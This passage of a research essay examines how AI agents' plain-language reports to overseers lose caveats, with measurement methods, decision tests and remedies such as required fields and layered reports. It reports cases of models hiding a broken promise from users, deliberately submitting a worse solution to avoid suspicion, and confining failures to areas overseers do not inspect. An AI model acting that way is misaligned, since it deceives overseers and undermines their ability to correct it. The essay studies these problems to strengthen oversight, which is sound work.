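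This is good evidence that reward training can teach a model to please its grader, but only indirect evidence about whether it teaches models to leave out caveats. In one example, the late version recalled that leadership regarded broken commitments as failures, reasoned that the grader would only run tests, and broke its promise without telling the user. An overseer would want to know about the broken promise. However, Højmark and colleagues chose the example as an illustration and did not measure how often the models left such facts out of their reports. Models that have also had safety training may behave differently.

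### Habit or strategy

Training can produce omissions that are neither clearly accidental nor clearly strategic. Suppose raters have often approved reports that express no doubts, and a model has learned to write that way. Approval explains the habit, but the model may not be considering approval when it writes. If it isn't, Højmark and colleagues would not call this reward-seeking, a term they reserve for models that represent the grader and let beliefs about it guide their behaviour. The omission is then accidental on the model's part, even though training selected for it.

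A test that counts caveats should detect a habit of omitting them, but it might miss strategic omission, because a model could include every caveat when it believes the testers want them and leave them out in ordinary use. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so a good result on an honesty test may show only that the model recognised what the test was for.

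The same method could help show whether a model omits warnings out of habit or as a strategy. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that graders reward full warnings while users want short reports, teach another copy the reverse, and count the warnings in each copy's reports. If the counts differed greatly, the omissions would depend on what the model had learned about its graders. If the counts hardly differed, habit would be the more likely explanation, provided the copies had retained what they were taught.

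Some concealment is strategic. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more than a buyer and chooses what to reveal. The standard result comes from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). The seller can stay silent but cannot lie, because the buyer can verify any statement. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer treats silence as bad news, every seller except the one with the worst product will disclose.

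Suppose a database change has a good, middling or poor test record, each equally likely. The chance that the change will work is 90 per cent with a good record, 50 per cent with a middling one and 20 per cent with a poor one. The agent is trained to make the overseer's estimate of this chance as high as possible. It can show the record or say nothing, but it cannot fake the record.

| Agents that stay silent | Chance of success implied by silence | Who would gain by disclosing |
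|---|---|---|
| All three | 53% | The agent with a good record |
| Middling and poor | 35% | The agent with a middling record |
| Poor only | 20% | Nobody |

At first, the agent with a middling record does better by staying silent like the others. Once the agent with a good record discloses, silence looks worse, so the middling agent discloses too. In the end, only an agent with a poor record would stay silent, so its silence reveals that record. Economists call this process unravelling.

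An overseer who infers nothing from silence stops the process. If the overseer keeps assuming that a silent agent's change has a 53 per cent chance of success, the agents with middling and poor records both stay silent. Their changes have an average chance of 35 per cent, so the overseer overestimates it by 18 percentage points.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple laboratory game to test whether people treat missing information as bad news. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do. These expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. An overseer may also get little feedback. If a model doesn't mention that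 a rollback is untested, for example, the omission causes no trouble until somebody needs the rollback.

Weaker overseers also miss omissions that more suspicion would not help them detect. Milgrom's result requires a decision-maker who can detect any withholding. Someone who has never heard of a rollback won't notice that a report fails to mention one, so they can't infer anything from the omission.

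Even an expert may not know why an agent is silent, since the agent may have nothing to report. Suppose that half of all agents have no test record, regardless of how good the change is. Agents with good or middling records will still disclose them, but most silent agents will now be ones with no record. A rational overseer would put the chance of success after silence at 45 per cent. An agent with a poor record can therefore gain 25 points by staying silent, because the overseer can't distinguish it from an agent with no record.

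The same logic applies to training, even if the model never reasons about its rater. Training would make disclosure more common if raters marked down any report that omitted the test results, but raters who didn't notice the omission would have no reason to prefer the fuller report.

### Rewards that push the other way

Training can also reward too much caution. If raters chose the version with a caveat 60 per cent of the time, the earlier calculation would apply in the opposite direction, and the model would include the caveat more than 98 per cent of the time, whether or not it was useful. When a report lists every conceivable doubt, readers can miss the untested rollback just as they would if the report left it out. Some models lean towards caution in particular tasks, as GPT-5.4 did when it rewrote scientific findings as news.

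Raters who discover omissions can also reverse the incentive. Suppose they choose the report without the caveat 60 per cent of the time when they miss the omission, but only 5 per cent of the time when they discover it. With these invented figures, they would prefer the fuller report overall if they discovered more than about 18 per cent of omissions, so even fairly patchy checking would reward honesty on average. The late version of o3 also responded strongly when it believed its grader valued honesty, breaking its promise less often than the early version did under the same belief.

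But an average can hide the most important omissions. If raters catch missing approvals but never notice missing rollback tests, training will encourage the model to report the approvals but may still reward it for leaving out the tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what an overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those areas.

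## How can the lost information be measured?

A developer who wants to know whether a model drops caveats needs a way to detect the missing ones. Researchers often evaluate plain-language texts with readability formulas, which can't do this because they take no account of the source. *Unsupervised Simplification of Legal Texts* (2022) gives the formula for the best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

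grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here it is applied to three versions of a report on the database change.

| Version | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change works and is ready. Nobody has tested the procedure for restoring the database. | 15 | 25 | 7.0 |
| The change works and is ready. No one has tried the undo step. | 13 | 15 | 0.6 |
| The change works and is ready. | 6 | 7 | 0.5 |

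Deleting the warning improves the score by more than six grades. Rewriting the warning in plain words improves it nearly as much, but a developer who chose the version with the lowest grade would still choose the one without the warning.

The formula is also a poor guide to how easy a text is to read. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight formulas with readers' ratings of 60 summaries from the experiments by August and colleagues. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, the most popular measure in the 18 papers on plain-language summaries they reviewed, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings. Language models did better, with correlations of up to 0.56. But like the formula, a model given only the simplified text can't check it against the source for missing information.

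Different readability formulas can also rank the same texts in opposite orders. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared medical abstracts simplified by human experts with versions simplified by two language models. The experts made the texts 9 per cent longer on average, and the models made them about 16 per cent shorter. Flesch-Kincaid rated the models' versions as easier (grades 11.5 and 11.8, against 12.7). The Dale-Chall formula, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, rated the experts' versions as easier (grade 9.4, against above grade 12 for the models').

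### When the reference text has already lost the caveat

Other measures compare a simplified text with a reference, usually one that a person wrote. SARI, the standard measure for simplification, scores how closely the words and phrases that a system adds, keeps and deletes match those that human writers added, kept and deleted. If the human writers deleted a caveat, a system scores higher for deleting it too.

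*Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* describes a competition entry whose prompt tells the model to remove confidence intervals. According to the paper, the prompt copies the style of Cochrane's plain-language summaries, which follow guidelines that call for removing these intervals. Claude Sonnet 4 achieved a SARI score of 47.43 with this prompt, the highest of any sentence-level entry. The competition rewarded these deletions, and they may well suit patients. But a company that used the same score to choose a model for reporting to overseers would favor models that leave out information about uncertainty.

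Reference texts can also be wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinicians' notes against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger of the two collections missing facts were the most common kind. The researchers therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. The equivalent for an agent would be to build the answer key from its log and test results instead of from a summary somebody has already approved.

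General similarity measures don't solve the problem either. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) found that for larger models, such as GPT-4, two popular ones (ROUGE and BERTScore) did not correlate with the number of omitted facts.

### Comparing certainty

If a claim appears in both texts, a researcher can ask which version sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues, who found that models inflate certainty more often than they reduce it, define the difference as

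δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

where c is the expressed certainty of a text, from 0 to 1. A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds surer. Their main measure, certainty distortion, is the share of texts for which δ is not zero. They also report increases and decreases separately. This matters because a model that inflated half its claims and weakened the other half could have an average δ of zero but a distortion of 100 per cent.

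The researchers have a model compare the two versions directly, because scoring each one separately misses small changes. GPT-5.4-mini receives them as "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is the original, and picks one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If both answers favor the same version but differ in strength, the researchers use the weaker one. If the answers favor different versions, the researchers count the pair as a tie.

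To validate the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs of texts. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average person, so the judge is likely to represent the typical reader better than any one annotator would. However, because people disagreed so much, their consensus is a rough target, and small differences between two models' scores mean little.

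### Checking a list of facts

A checklist specifies in advance what the text must contain, so unlike a certainty comparison, it can reveal a caveat that has disappeared completely. For *MIRA*, a study of how models answer technical and plainly worded medical questions, Xu and colleagues used medical guidelines to write a checklist for each question. The list for folic acid in pregnancy includes what the vitamin does, when the neural tube closes, the standard dose of 0.4 mg a day and when to take it, and the higher dose for women at high risk. A model judge used the lists to score the answers.

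On a sample of 230 answers, the model's scores for missing substance, completeness and practical guidance agreed well with people's. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.77 and 0.82. This isn't directly comparable with the alpha of 0.25 for certainty, which measures agreement among people, but a list probably makes judging easier because it gives the judge something definite to look for. The kappa values measure agreement on the overall score, not on which fact was missing.

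Fox and colleagues' experiment shows how much a judge depends on such a list. They put one error into each of a set of medical notes, then had eight versions of a model judge score the flawed and intact notes against the transcript. Counting ties as half, the judges ranked the flawed note lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when it was an omission. Chance would give 50 per cent. *AbsenceBench* (2025) also found that models were poor at detecting omitted text, and that fewer omissions made the task harder. A report that lacks a single crucial caveat may therefore be among the hardest to catch.

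Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. One version of this method flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. Another flagged 36.9 per cent and 6.2 per cent respectively. Both missed most omissions, and they did worst when another part of the note repeated the missing fact. An automatic count of lost caveats is therefore likely to be too low. The lead researcher works for a company that sells such evaluations, but the company's own judge scored only 52 per cent on omissions. Most of the judges ran without extended reasoning, so they might do better with it.

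### Asking what only the source can answer

A checklist shows whether a fact is present but may not show whether the wording has become too vague to be useful. Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *InfoLossQA*, test for both with questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find information in the source that the simplified text omits or leaves vague.
2. Mark the passage in the source, and the vague wording if there is any.
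3. Write a question that makes sense to someone who has read only the simplified text.
4. Answer it in plain language from the source.

One trial found that electrically stimulating the legs during an arm exercise improved the function of an artery in the arm, in both single and repeated sessions. In the simplified version, this became a claim that the stimulation could "improve arm function". Two questions can no longer be answered from the text: over what periods does the stimulation help, and how did the researchers measure its effect? A reader might also wrongly conclude that patients' arms became stronger.

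Annotators wrote 1,000 such questions about 104 medical abstracts that GPT-4 had simplified. In 74 per cent of them, the information had become too vague, and in the other 26 per cent it was completely missing, so a search for deleted sentences would have missed most of the losses. Methods sections accounted for 42 per cent of the questions and conclusions for less than 4 per cent, so an overseer who checked only that the conclusion was still there would learn little about how far to trust it.

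People disagreed about what counted as a loss here too. Two annotators who worked on the same abstract agreed moderately about which sentences had lost information (an alpha of 0.50) but often marked different words. GPT-4 fully identified only 28 per cent of the losses that people had found, and a system that checked one fact at a time at least partly identified 43 per cent. These models are old, but the results suggest that people should write the questions for any important test.

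Trienes and colleagues told annotators to imagine a patient who wanted to understand the trial. For oversight, annotators would have to imagine someone deciding whether to refuse a change. A tester could ask an overseer who had read only the plain report, "Has anyone tested the rollback?", and allow "can't tell" as an answer. That answer would show that the report left the information out. A mistaken "yes" would be worse, because the omission would also have misled the overseer.

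### Testing decisions

A decision test checks whether the information a text has lost matters, which the measures so far do not. People or models read different reports about the same actions, then approve or refuse them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues ran one with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In one case, a user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send a file called report.csv, which it had built from the raw invoice data. The tool and the recipient were both permitted, so nothing in the request looked wrong.

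Each volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests. Volunteers approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 32.5 per cent when they saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log. They took a median of 39 seconds per decision with the full version and 16 with the short one. The comparison isn't a pure test of simplification, because nobody rewrote the log for a lay reader. But the short description left out the user's restriction, which is the kind of condition a plain report can lose.

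An overseer can avoid every unsafe approval by refusing everything, so a test also needs legitimate requests. Signal detection theory separates how well someone distinguishes good cases from bad ones (sensitivity, d′) from how ready they are to refuse (the criterion, c):

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests refused, F is the share of legitimate requests refused, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse. The published rates give these results:

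| | Short description | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 45.0% | 67.5% |
| Legitimate requests refused | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.26 | 1.60 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The full log made the volunteers better at telling the requests apart and more inclined to refuse. These values are approximate because they combine the results of all the volunteers in each group.

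Tests of model overseers also need to measure how often they reject correct answers, not only how many errors they catch. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations, each accompanied by an account of how an assistant had verified it. The evidence against a bad recommendation was always visible, and the models caught at least 99 per cent of the errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58 to 96 per cent. A test with only bad recommendations would have rated that model nearly perfect.

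Measuring the loss requires recording overseers' decisions as well as their impressions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a programming agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

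The decisions also need a right answer that doesn't depend much on luck. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) judged market reports by the profits of people and models who traded on them. Neither the people nor the models consistently beat chance when relying only on summaries. This could be because the summaries left out something useful, or because the market was unpredictable whatever they contained. A tester who plants a fault in a database change knows which decision is correct.

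### Weighting omissions by consequence

A retention rate counts every caveat equally, even though some matter far more than others. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* instead weights each missing fact by its importance to a diagnosis. In its example, leaving out a patient's slightly reduced heart function scores 0.5 and leaving out a trip to Vermont scores 0.1.

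For the database change, a simple weight is the chance that a problem occurs multiplied by its cost. With invented figures, two plain reports might compare like this:

| Caveat in the full report | Chance | Cost | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the rollback | 5% | 100 | 5.0 | Dropped | Kept |
| Searches may be slow for an hour | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | Kept | Dropped |
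| One old report may need new column names | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | Kept | Dropped |
| The log file may fill up sooner | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | Kept | Dropped |
| **Retention rate** | | | | **75%** | **25%** |
| **Weighted retention** | | | | **17%** | **83%** |

Report A keeps three times as many caveats, but Report B is much more useful to the overseer.

The administrator's missing approval is a condition, so it doesn't belong in this sum. If it had a weight, a report could make up for leaving it out by including enough minor warnings. A safer rule is to fail any report that drops a condition, whatever its weighted score.

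The weights are only useful if different people would assign similar ones. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of the same medical details barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.18. Agreement rose to 0.66 with a written guide to severity. The researchers had also changed the pair of models and the set of details, so the guide may not explain the whole improvement. Two clinicians later used the guide on separate samples, and none of their 32 grades differed from the original by more than one step. Testers should write such a guide and fix the weights before they see any simplified report, so they can't excuse an omission afterwards.

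### Auditing what people understand

All these methods start with a text, but in October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed starting with the people responsible for it. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the staff who had directed the work and accepted its results. The staff would get little notice and could not use AI to produce their answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to show adequate understanding. They would need in-depth knowledge of the design, the code's behaviour and the reasons for decisions, and familiarity with the results, but would not have to explain a model's inner workings.

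If they failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem. If they failed repeatedly, the unit's authority to release anything would be suspended. Individuals would not face discipline, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they didn't know.

The number of audits depends on how common poor understanding is. If a share f of the work would fail, the number of random audits needed for a probability p of finding at least one failure is

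n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

rounded up. For a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure, auditors would need 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, but 90 if one in twenty would. At the lower rate they would do better to target work that shows signs of poor review. One possible sign is how much reviewers write. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, human comments per line on code known to involve AI had fallen by mid-2026 to 36 per cent of the early 2024 rate for all code. For other code they had fallen to 46 per cent, so AI authorship alone doesn't explain the decline.

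An audit could reveal losses that comparing texts would miss, such as when the full report was accurate but nobody read it. The audit alone would not show why someone failed to understand, but auditors could investigate by comparing the person's answers with the report they received. If the report did not contain the answer to a missed question, the report is the more likely cause. The standard also has a gap, because one colleague's knowledge is enough for a pass even if the person who approved the work knew very little. Nobody has piloted these audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules need testing in practice.

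### A combined test for oversight

None of these measures is enough alone, but they can share one set of cases. A test for agents that propose database changes could work as follows:

1. Engineers prepare pairs of changes that look alike, one sound and one with a planted fault. Some sound changes also carry caveats, so that refusing everything with a warning is not a winning strategy.
2. They list the caveats and conditions from the logs and test results, then assign the weights.
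3. The agent writes a full report and a plain one, in answer to questions in the overseers' own words.
4. Judges check each listed item in both reports and record whether it is present, vague or missing. They compare the certainty of the claims that remain.
5. Overseers with a realistic time limit read one version and approve the change, refuse it or ask for more information.
6. Only after deciding do they answer questions about the rollback, the approval and other listed items, since asking earlier would alert them to what the report left out.

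Checking the full report against the logs in the fourth step shows what the agent left out before it simplified anything. For the fifth step, the testers should prepare four versions of each report:

| | With every caveat | With only the caveats in the agent's plain report |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical wording** | The full report | The full report, minus the caveats that the plain one lost |
| **Plain wording** | The plain report, with the lost caveats restored in simple words | The plain report as the agent wrote it |

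Comparing the columns shows how much harm the missing caveats do, and comparing the rows shows how much the plain wording helps. If overseers approve the fewest faulty changes with the plain version that includes the caveats (bottom left), the agent should keep writing plainly but include the caveats. If restoring the caveats makes no difference, the overseers are probably not noticing them or not acting on them. In both comparisons, testers should count refusals of sound changes as well as approvals of faulty ones.

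Such a test needs a lot of decisions. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, another display presented the same facts as the full log but organised them around the action's consequences. Volunteers approved 24.2 per cent of unsafe requests with this display and 32.5 per cent with the log, but with 120 unsafe requests per group, the difference could have been due to chance. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that size would require about 460 unsafe requests per group, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

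## Do instructions, required fields and layered documents keep the caveats in?

An organisation that wants its writers to keep caveats can ask them to, give them a form with a space for each caveat, or attach the full document to the short version. All three methods predate language models. Researchers have tested requests on press officers and forms on readers of drug information.

### Asking press officers for caveats

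News stories tend to match the press releases behind them, but this could be because some papers are easy to exaggerate. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of whether the wording of a release makes a difference. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 health releases just before publication. For one group of releases, the researchers suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, with "may increase" for a correlational study and "increases" for an experiment. For another, they suggested adding a statement about cause, such as that an observational study could not show that wine had caused extra cancers. A third group received both suggestions, and a control group received only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could accept, edit or reject the changes. Coders who did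 not know which group each release was in then examined 2,257 news stories.

| Share of news stories with | Suggestion made | No suggestion | Release had the feature | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

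The two columns on the left show the intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as randomised, whether or not press offices followed the suggestions. Only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and the evidence for it is weak because press offices changed just nine headlines on the researchers' advice. The two columns on the right show the as-treated analysis, which compares releases by what they finally contained. The differences there are much larger, but this comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, so other factors could explain them. For example, careful press offices may deal with careful journalists.

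The two analyses differ so much because the randomised groups ended up with similar releases. Many drafts were cautious before the researchers saw them, and press offices rejected about 40 per cent of the suggested statements about cause. Such a statement appeared in 40 per cent of releases in the groups that were offered one, compared with 17 per cent of the others.

For these statements, the two analyses agree more closely than the table suggests. The suggestions raised the share of releases with a statement by 23 percentage points and the share of stories with one by 5 points. If the suggestions affected the news only through the releases, adding a statement to a release put one into about 5 ÷ 23, or 22 per cent, of its stories, close to the as-treated figure of 20 per cent. The randomised estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, but the best guess from either analysis is that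 when a release included the caveat, about four in five stories still left it out.

The trial found no sign that caution reduced news coverage. Fifty-five per cent of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more cautious claims. When they suggested a statement about cause, 53 per cent made the news, compared with 56 per cent when they did not, which is not a significant difference. Of the releases that actually contained such a statement, 66 per cent made the news, compared with 52 per cent of the rest.

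Press offices also seem to have become more careful without anyone editing their drafts. In December 2014 the *BMJ* published the first study of exaggeration in UK university press releases, which attracted wide attention. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the first half of 2014 with releases from the first half of 2015. It covered 98 releases from the same 20 universities and the *BMJ*, all about correlational research whose papers had not made a causal claim. The share of releases that made a causal claim anyway fell from 28 to 13 per cent. The share of news stories that did so fell from 30 to 20 per cent, which was not statistically significant but is about what one would expect if stories follow releases.

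A before-and-after comparison can't show that the publicity caused the fall. There was no comparison group of press offices that hadn't heard of the study, and staff may have changed or responded to other criticism. The rate in 2011, on a similar measure, was 19 per cent, so 2014 may have been a bad year. If publicity did help, it worked on people who cared how their releases looked. The nearest equivalent for AI would be publishing how often each company's models drop caveats.

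### A table with a space for harms

With a form, the writer doesn't have to remember what to include. In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) describe a one-page table they designed to show what happens to patients with and without a drug. The box for aripiprazole, as an added treatment for depression, shows that an extra 11 per cent of patients had a clinically important improvement and an extra 21 per cent developed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still. With both figures on one page, a reader can weigh the benefit against the harm.

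In a US trial with 231 people, 68 per cent of those who saw drug advertisements with the box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw standard advertisements. In a second trial, according to Dartmouth Medicine, 72 per cent of people with the box and 9 per cent without it correctly identified how much a heart drug reduced the risk of a heart attack. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

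These results come from the designers of the box, who also founded a company in the field. People with the box had more information as well as a better layout, because standard advertisements seldom give figures for benefit, so the results combine the effects of both. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, isolated the effect of layout by giving 2,305 UK adults the same facts about either the flu vaccine or antibiotics for ear infections, in a table or a paragraph.

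| | Table | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly with the facts in view | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Questions answered correctly from memory about six weeks later | 29.8% | 27.7% |
| Would recommend the treatment to a relative | 63.4% | 61.3% |

The table improved understanding but barely affected memory, and it did not change decisions. Neither treatment was clearly right or wrong, so the unchanged decisions don't count against the table. The gain in understanding may not be reliable, since a systematic review, *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, describes two studies of cancer prognosis in which tables did no better than text. A facts box therefore probably helps mostly by making someone supply the information, rather than through its layout.

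Explaining why a caveat matters also helps. In a trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin gave some participants a short explanation that a drug can lower cholesterol without being shown to prevent heart attacks. Of this group, 71 per cent chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59 per cent of those given no explanation. A similar note about the uncertain safety of new drugs raised the share who chose an equally effective older drug from 34 to 53 per cent. For the database change, "rollback not tested" would therefore probably work better if it were followed by "so we may not be able to recover the data if this fails".

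### Telling a model to be accurate

The simplest equivalent for a language model is a sentence in its prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a bare request for a summary with two longer prompts: a "systematic" one with instructions to take a deep breath and work step by step, and an "accuracy" one with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts used, only 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did with each prompt.

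| Model | Bare request | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Across all the models tested, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, with Claude the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. The prompt didn't mention scope. "Dulaglutide is effective" is not obviously inaccurate, so a model could drop the dose and duration without breaking the instruction. That would explain why the prompt didn't reduce broad conclusions, but not why it increased them.

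Belem and colleagues got better results with three instructions, added one at a time: keep the meaning, do not invent anything, and do not change the certainty. With all three, the share of scientific findings whose certainty changed fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrasing and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news-style rewriting. The instructions about meaning and invention reduced the errors but left the models more likely to raise certainty than to lower it. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, and that balance helps little if an overseer's own report is one of those that changed.

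Xu and colleagues' *MIRA* study tested medical questions in technical and plain wording. They worked with medical experts to write a longer prompt that told the model to adapt its language to the user while keeping the medical content the same. Where relevant, answers had to cover the underlying mechanism, the limits of what is safe, when to seek care and what to do next. The prompt also banned stock disclaimers, empty reassurance and unexplained referrals to a doctor.

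With the prompt, the average score on a scale from 1 (nothing missing) to 5 (only stock phrases) fell by about 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus. These figures understate the improvement because the scale starts at 1. The distance from a perfect score shrank by about 14 per cent for Claude and 10 per cent for Qwen. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly. DeepSeek V4 Pro got worse by 0.054 points, although its practical guidance improved a little on average. Its answers had been the fullest without the prompt, so it had the least room to improve. Of its 4,320 new answers, 892 were thinner than the originals, 683 were fuller, and the rest scored the same.

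These studies don't contradict one another, because they tested different things.

| | Summarising abstracts | Rewriting sentences | Answering medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prompt asked for | No inaccuracies | Same meaning, nothing invented, same certainty | Named kinds of content |
| What counted as a fault | A broad conclusion | Any change in certainty | Missing substance |
| Who judged | People | A model | A model |
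| Result | Worse, except for Claude | Better, but about 40% still changed | Better for four of five models |

In two of the studies, the same prompt also had opposite effects on Claude and DeepSeek. Still, the instructions that worked best named the information to keep. This is only a pattern across the studies, because none of them compared a general request with a specific one on the same task. For a report on a database change, the pattern suggests that "state whether anyone has tested the rollback" would work better than "be accurate".

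### The randomness setting

Developers can also adjust a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. At 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important summaries. But Belem and colleagues found that changes in certainty were 9 to 20 per cent more frequent at 0 than at 1, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain.

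The comparisons used different settings and mostly different models, and scope and certainty can change independently. The task may matter too. The most likely summary of an abstract may stay close to its wording, but a paraphrase has to change the wording, and the most likely replacement for a hedge may be a stronger phrase. This is a guess, and nobody has tested both scope and certainty on the same texts. Xu and colleagues ran all their original prompts at temperature 0 and still found missing content, so a low temperature does not prevent omissions.

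### Putting the requirement back into the record

Sun and colleagues studied how requirements weaken when one agent summarises work for another. They tried two remedies on the same 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. The first restored the four fields that make a requirement binding, including the stop status and the fallback. The second left the handoff unchanged and told the next agent to check for visible authorisation.

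| Remedy | Next agent recognised the requirement | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except one of the other fields | 91–92% | 0% |
| Instruction to check authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

Most of the benefit came from the stop status. In a separate test with new handoffs, adding only the stop status (such as "do not run this yet") reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, while adding only the prerequisite (such as "administrator approval is missing") left them at 73.4 per cent. The agents had been told to stop only for explicit requirements, which probably enlarged this effect.

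The two remedies work almost equally well for the next action, but only repairing the record protects every decision that depends on it. If a note describes the administrator's approval as a formality, that description remains after one agent has checked for authorisation and held back the database change. An overseer who reads the note the next day, or another agent that uses it to plan the following week's work, has not been told to check.

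Sun and colleagues could restore the fields because they had the original requirements. A company would also need to store its original requirements. Ordinary software could copy an approval requirement straight from the system that controls permissions, so no model could reword it. Doubts are harder to copy this way, because the only evidence that nobody tested the rollback may be that the logs don't show a test.

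A fixed structure helps even if a model fills it in. Multi-step compression that preserved the structure of the handoff weakened 27.8 per cent of requirements, compared with 97.2 per cent for ordinary multi-step compression, and led to no forbidden actions. It still dropped the responsible party in 22 per cent of cases.

A writer can also fill a required field with a less serious warning and leave out a more serious one. Schwartz and Woloshin describe the US label for zoledronic acid, a drug for high blood calcium in cancer patients. The label warned that an unapproved higher dose could damage the kidneys, but did not mention that deaths in the trials had risen from 19 to 33 per cent at that dose. The label would still have passed a check that looked only for a warning about the dose.

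### A short version linked to the full one

A layered document puts a short, plain version first and the detail underneath. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes this format for privacy policies, where people can read as far down as they want. If a report used this format, an overseer would get a plain version they can follow, and a colleague with more expertise could open the technical one.

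How useful this is depends on the links. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) proposes linking every line of a simplified policy to the exact passage it came from, and also letting readers go from the full text to the simplified version. Links from the short version let an overseer check its claims. For example, an overseer who reads that a change works can click through to see which tests it passed. But these links don't lead to a caveat that the short version leaves out, because there is no line to click on.

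Links from the full report to the plain one could reveal omitted caveats. Software could list every passage in the full report that has no counterpart in the plain one. Most of these omissions would be harmless, but the list would include "nobody has tested the rollback", and a reviewer could search it for warnings much faster than they could reread the whole report.

Layering can also hide important details. The scrollytelling paper warns that companies can use it this way, and an AI agent rewarded for approvals could do so by mentioning only on page nine that a rollback is untested. Someone with a few minutes for each decision will usually read only the top layer. Conditions and serious risks therefore belong there, even if they make it longer, and the evidence for them can go in the lower layers.

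### Automatic checks that call in a person

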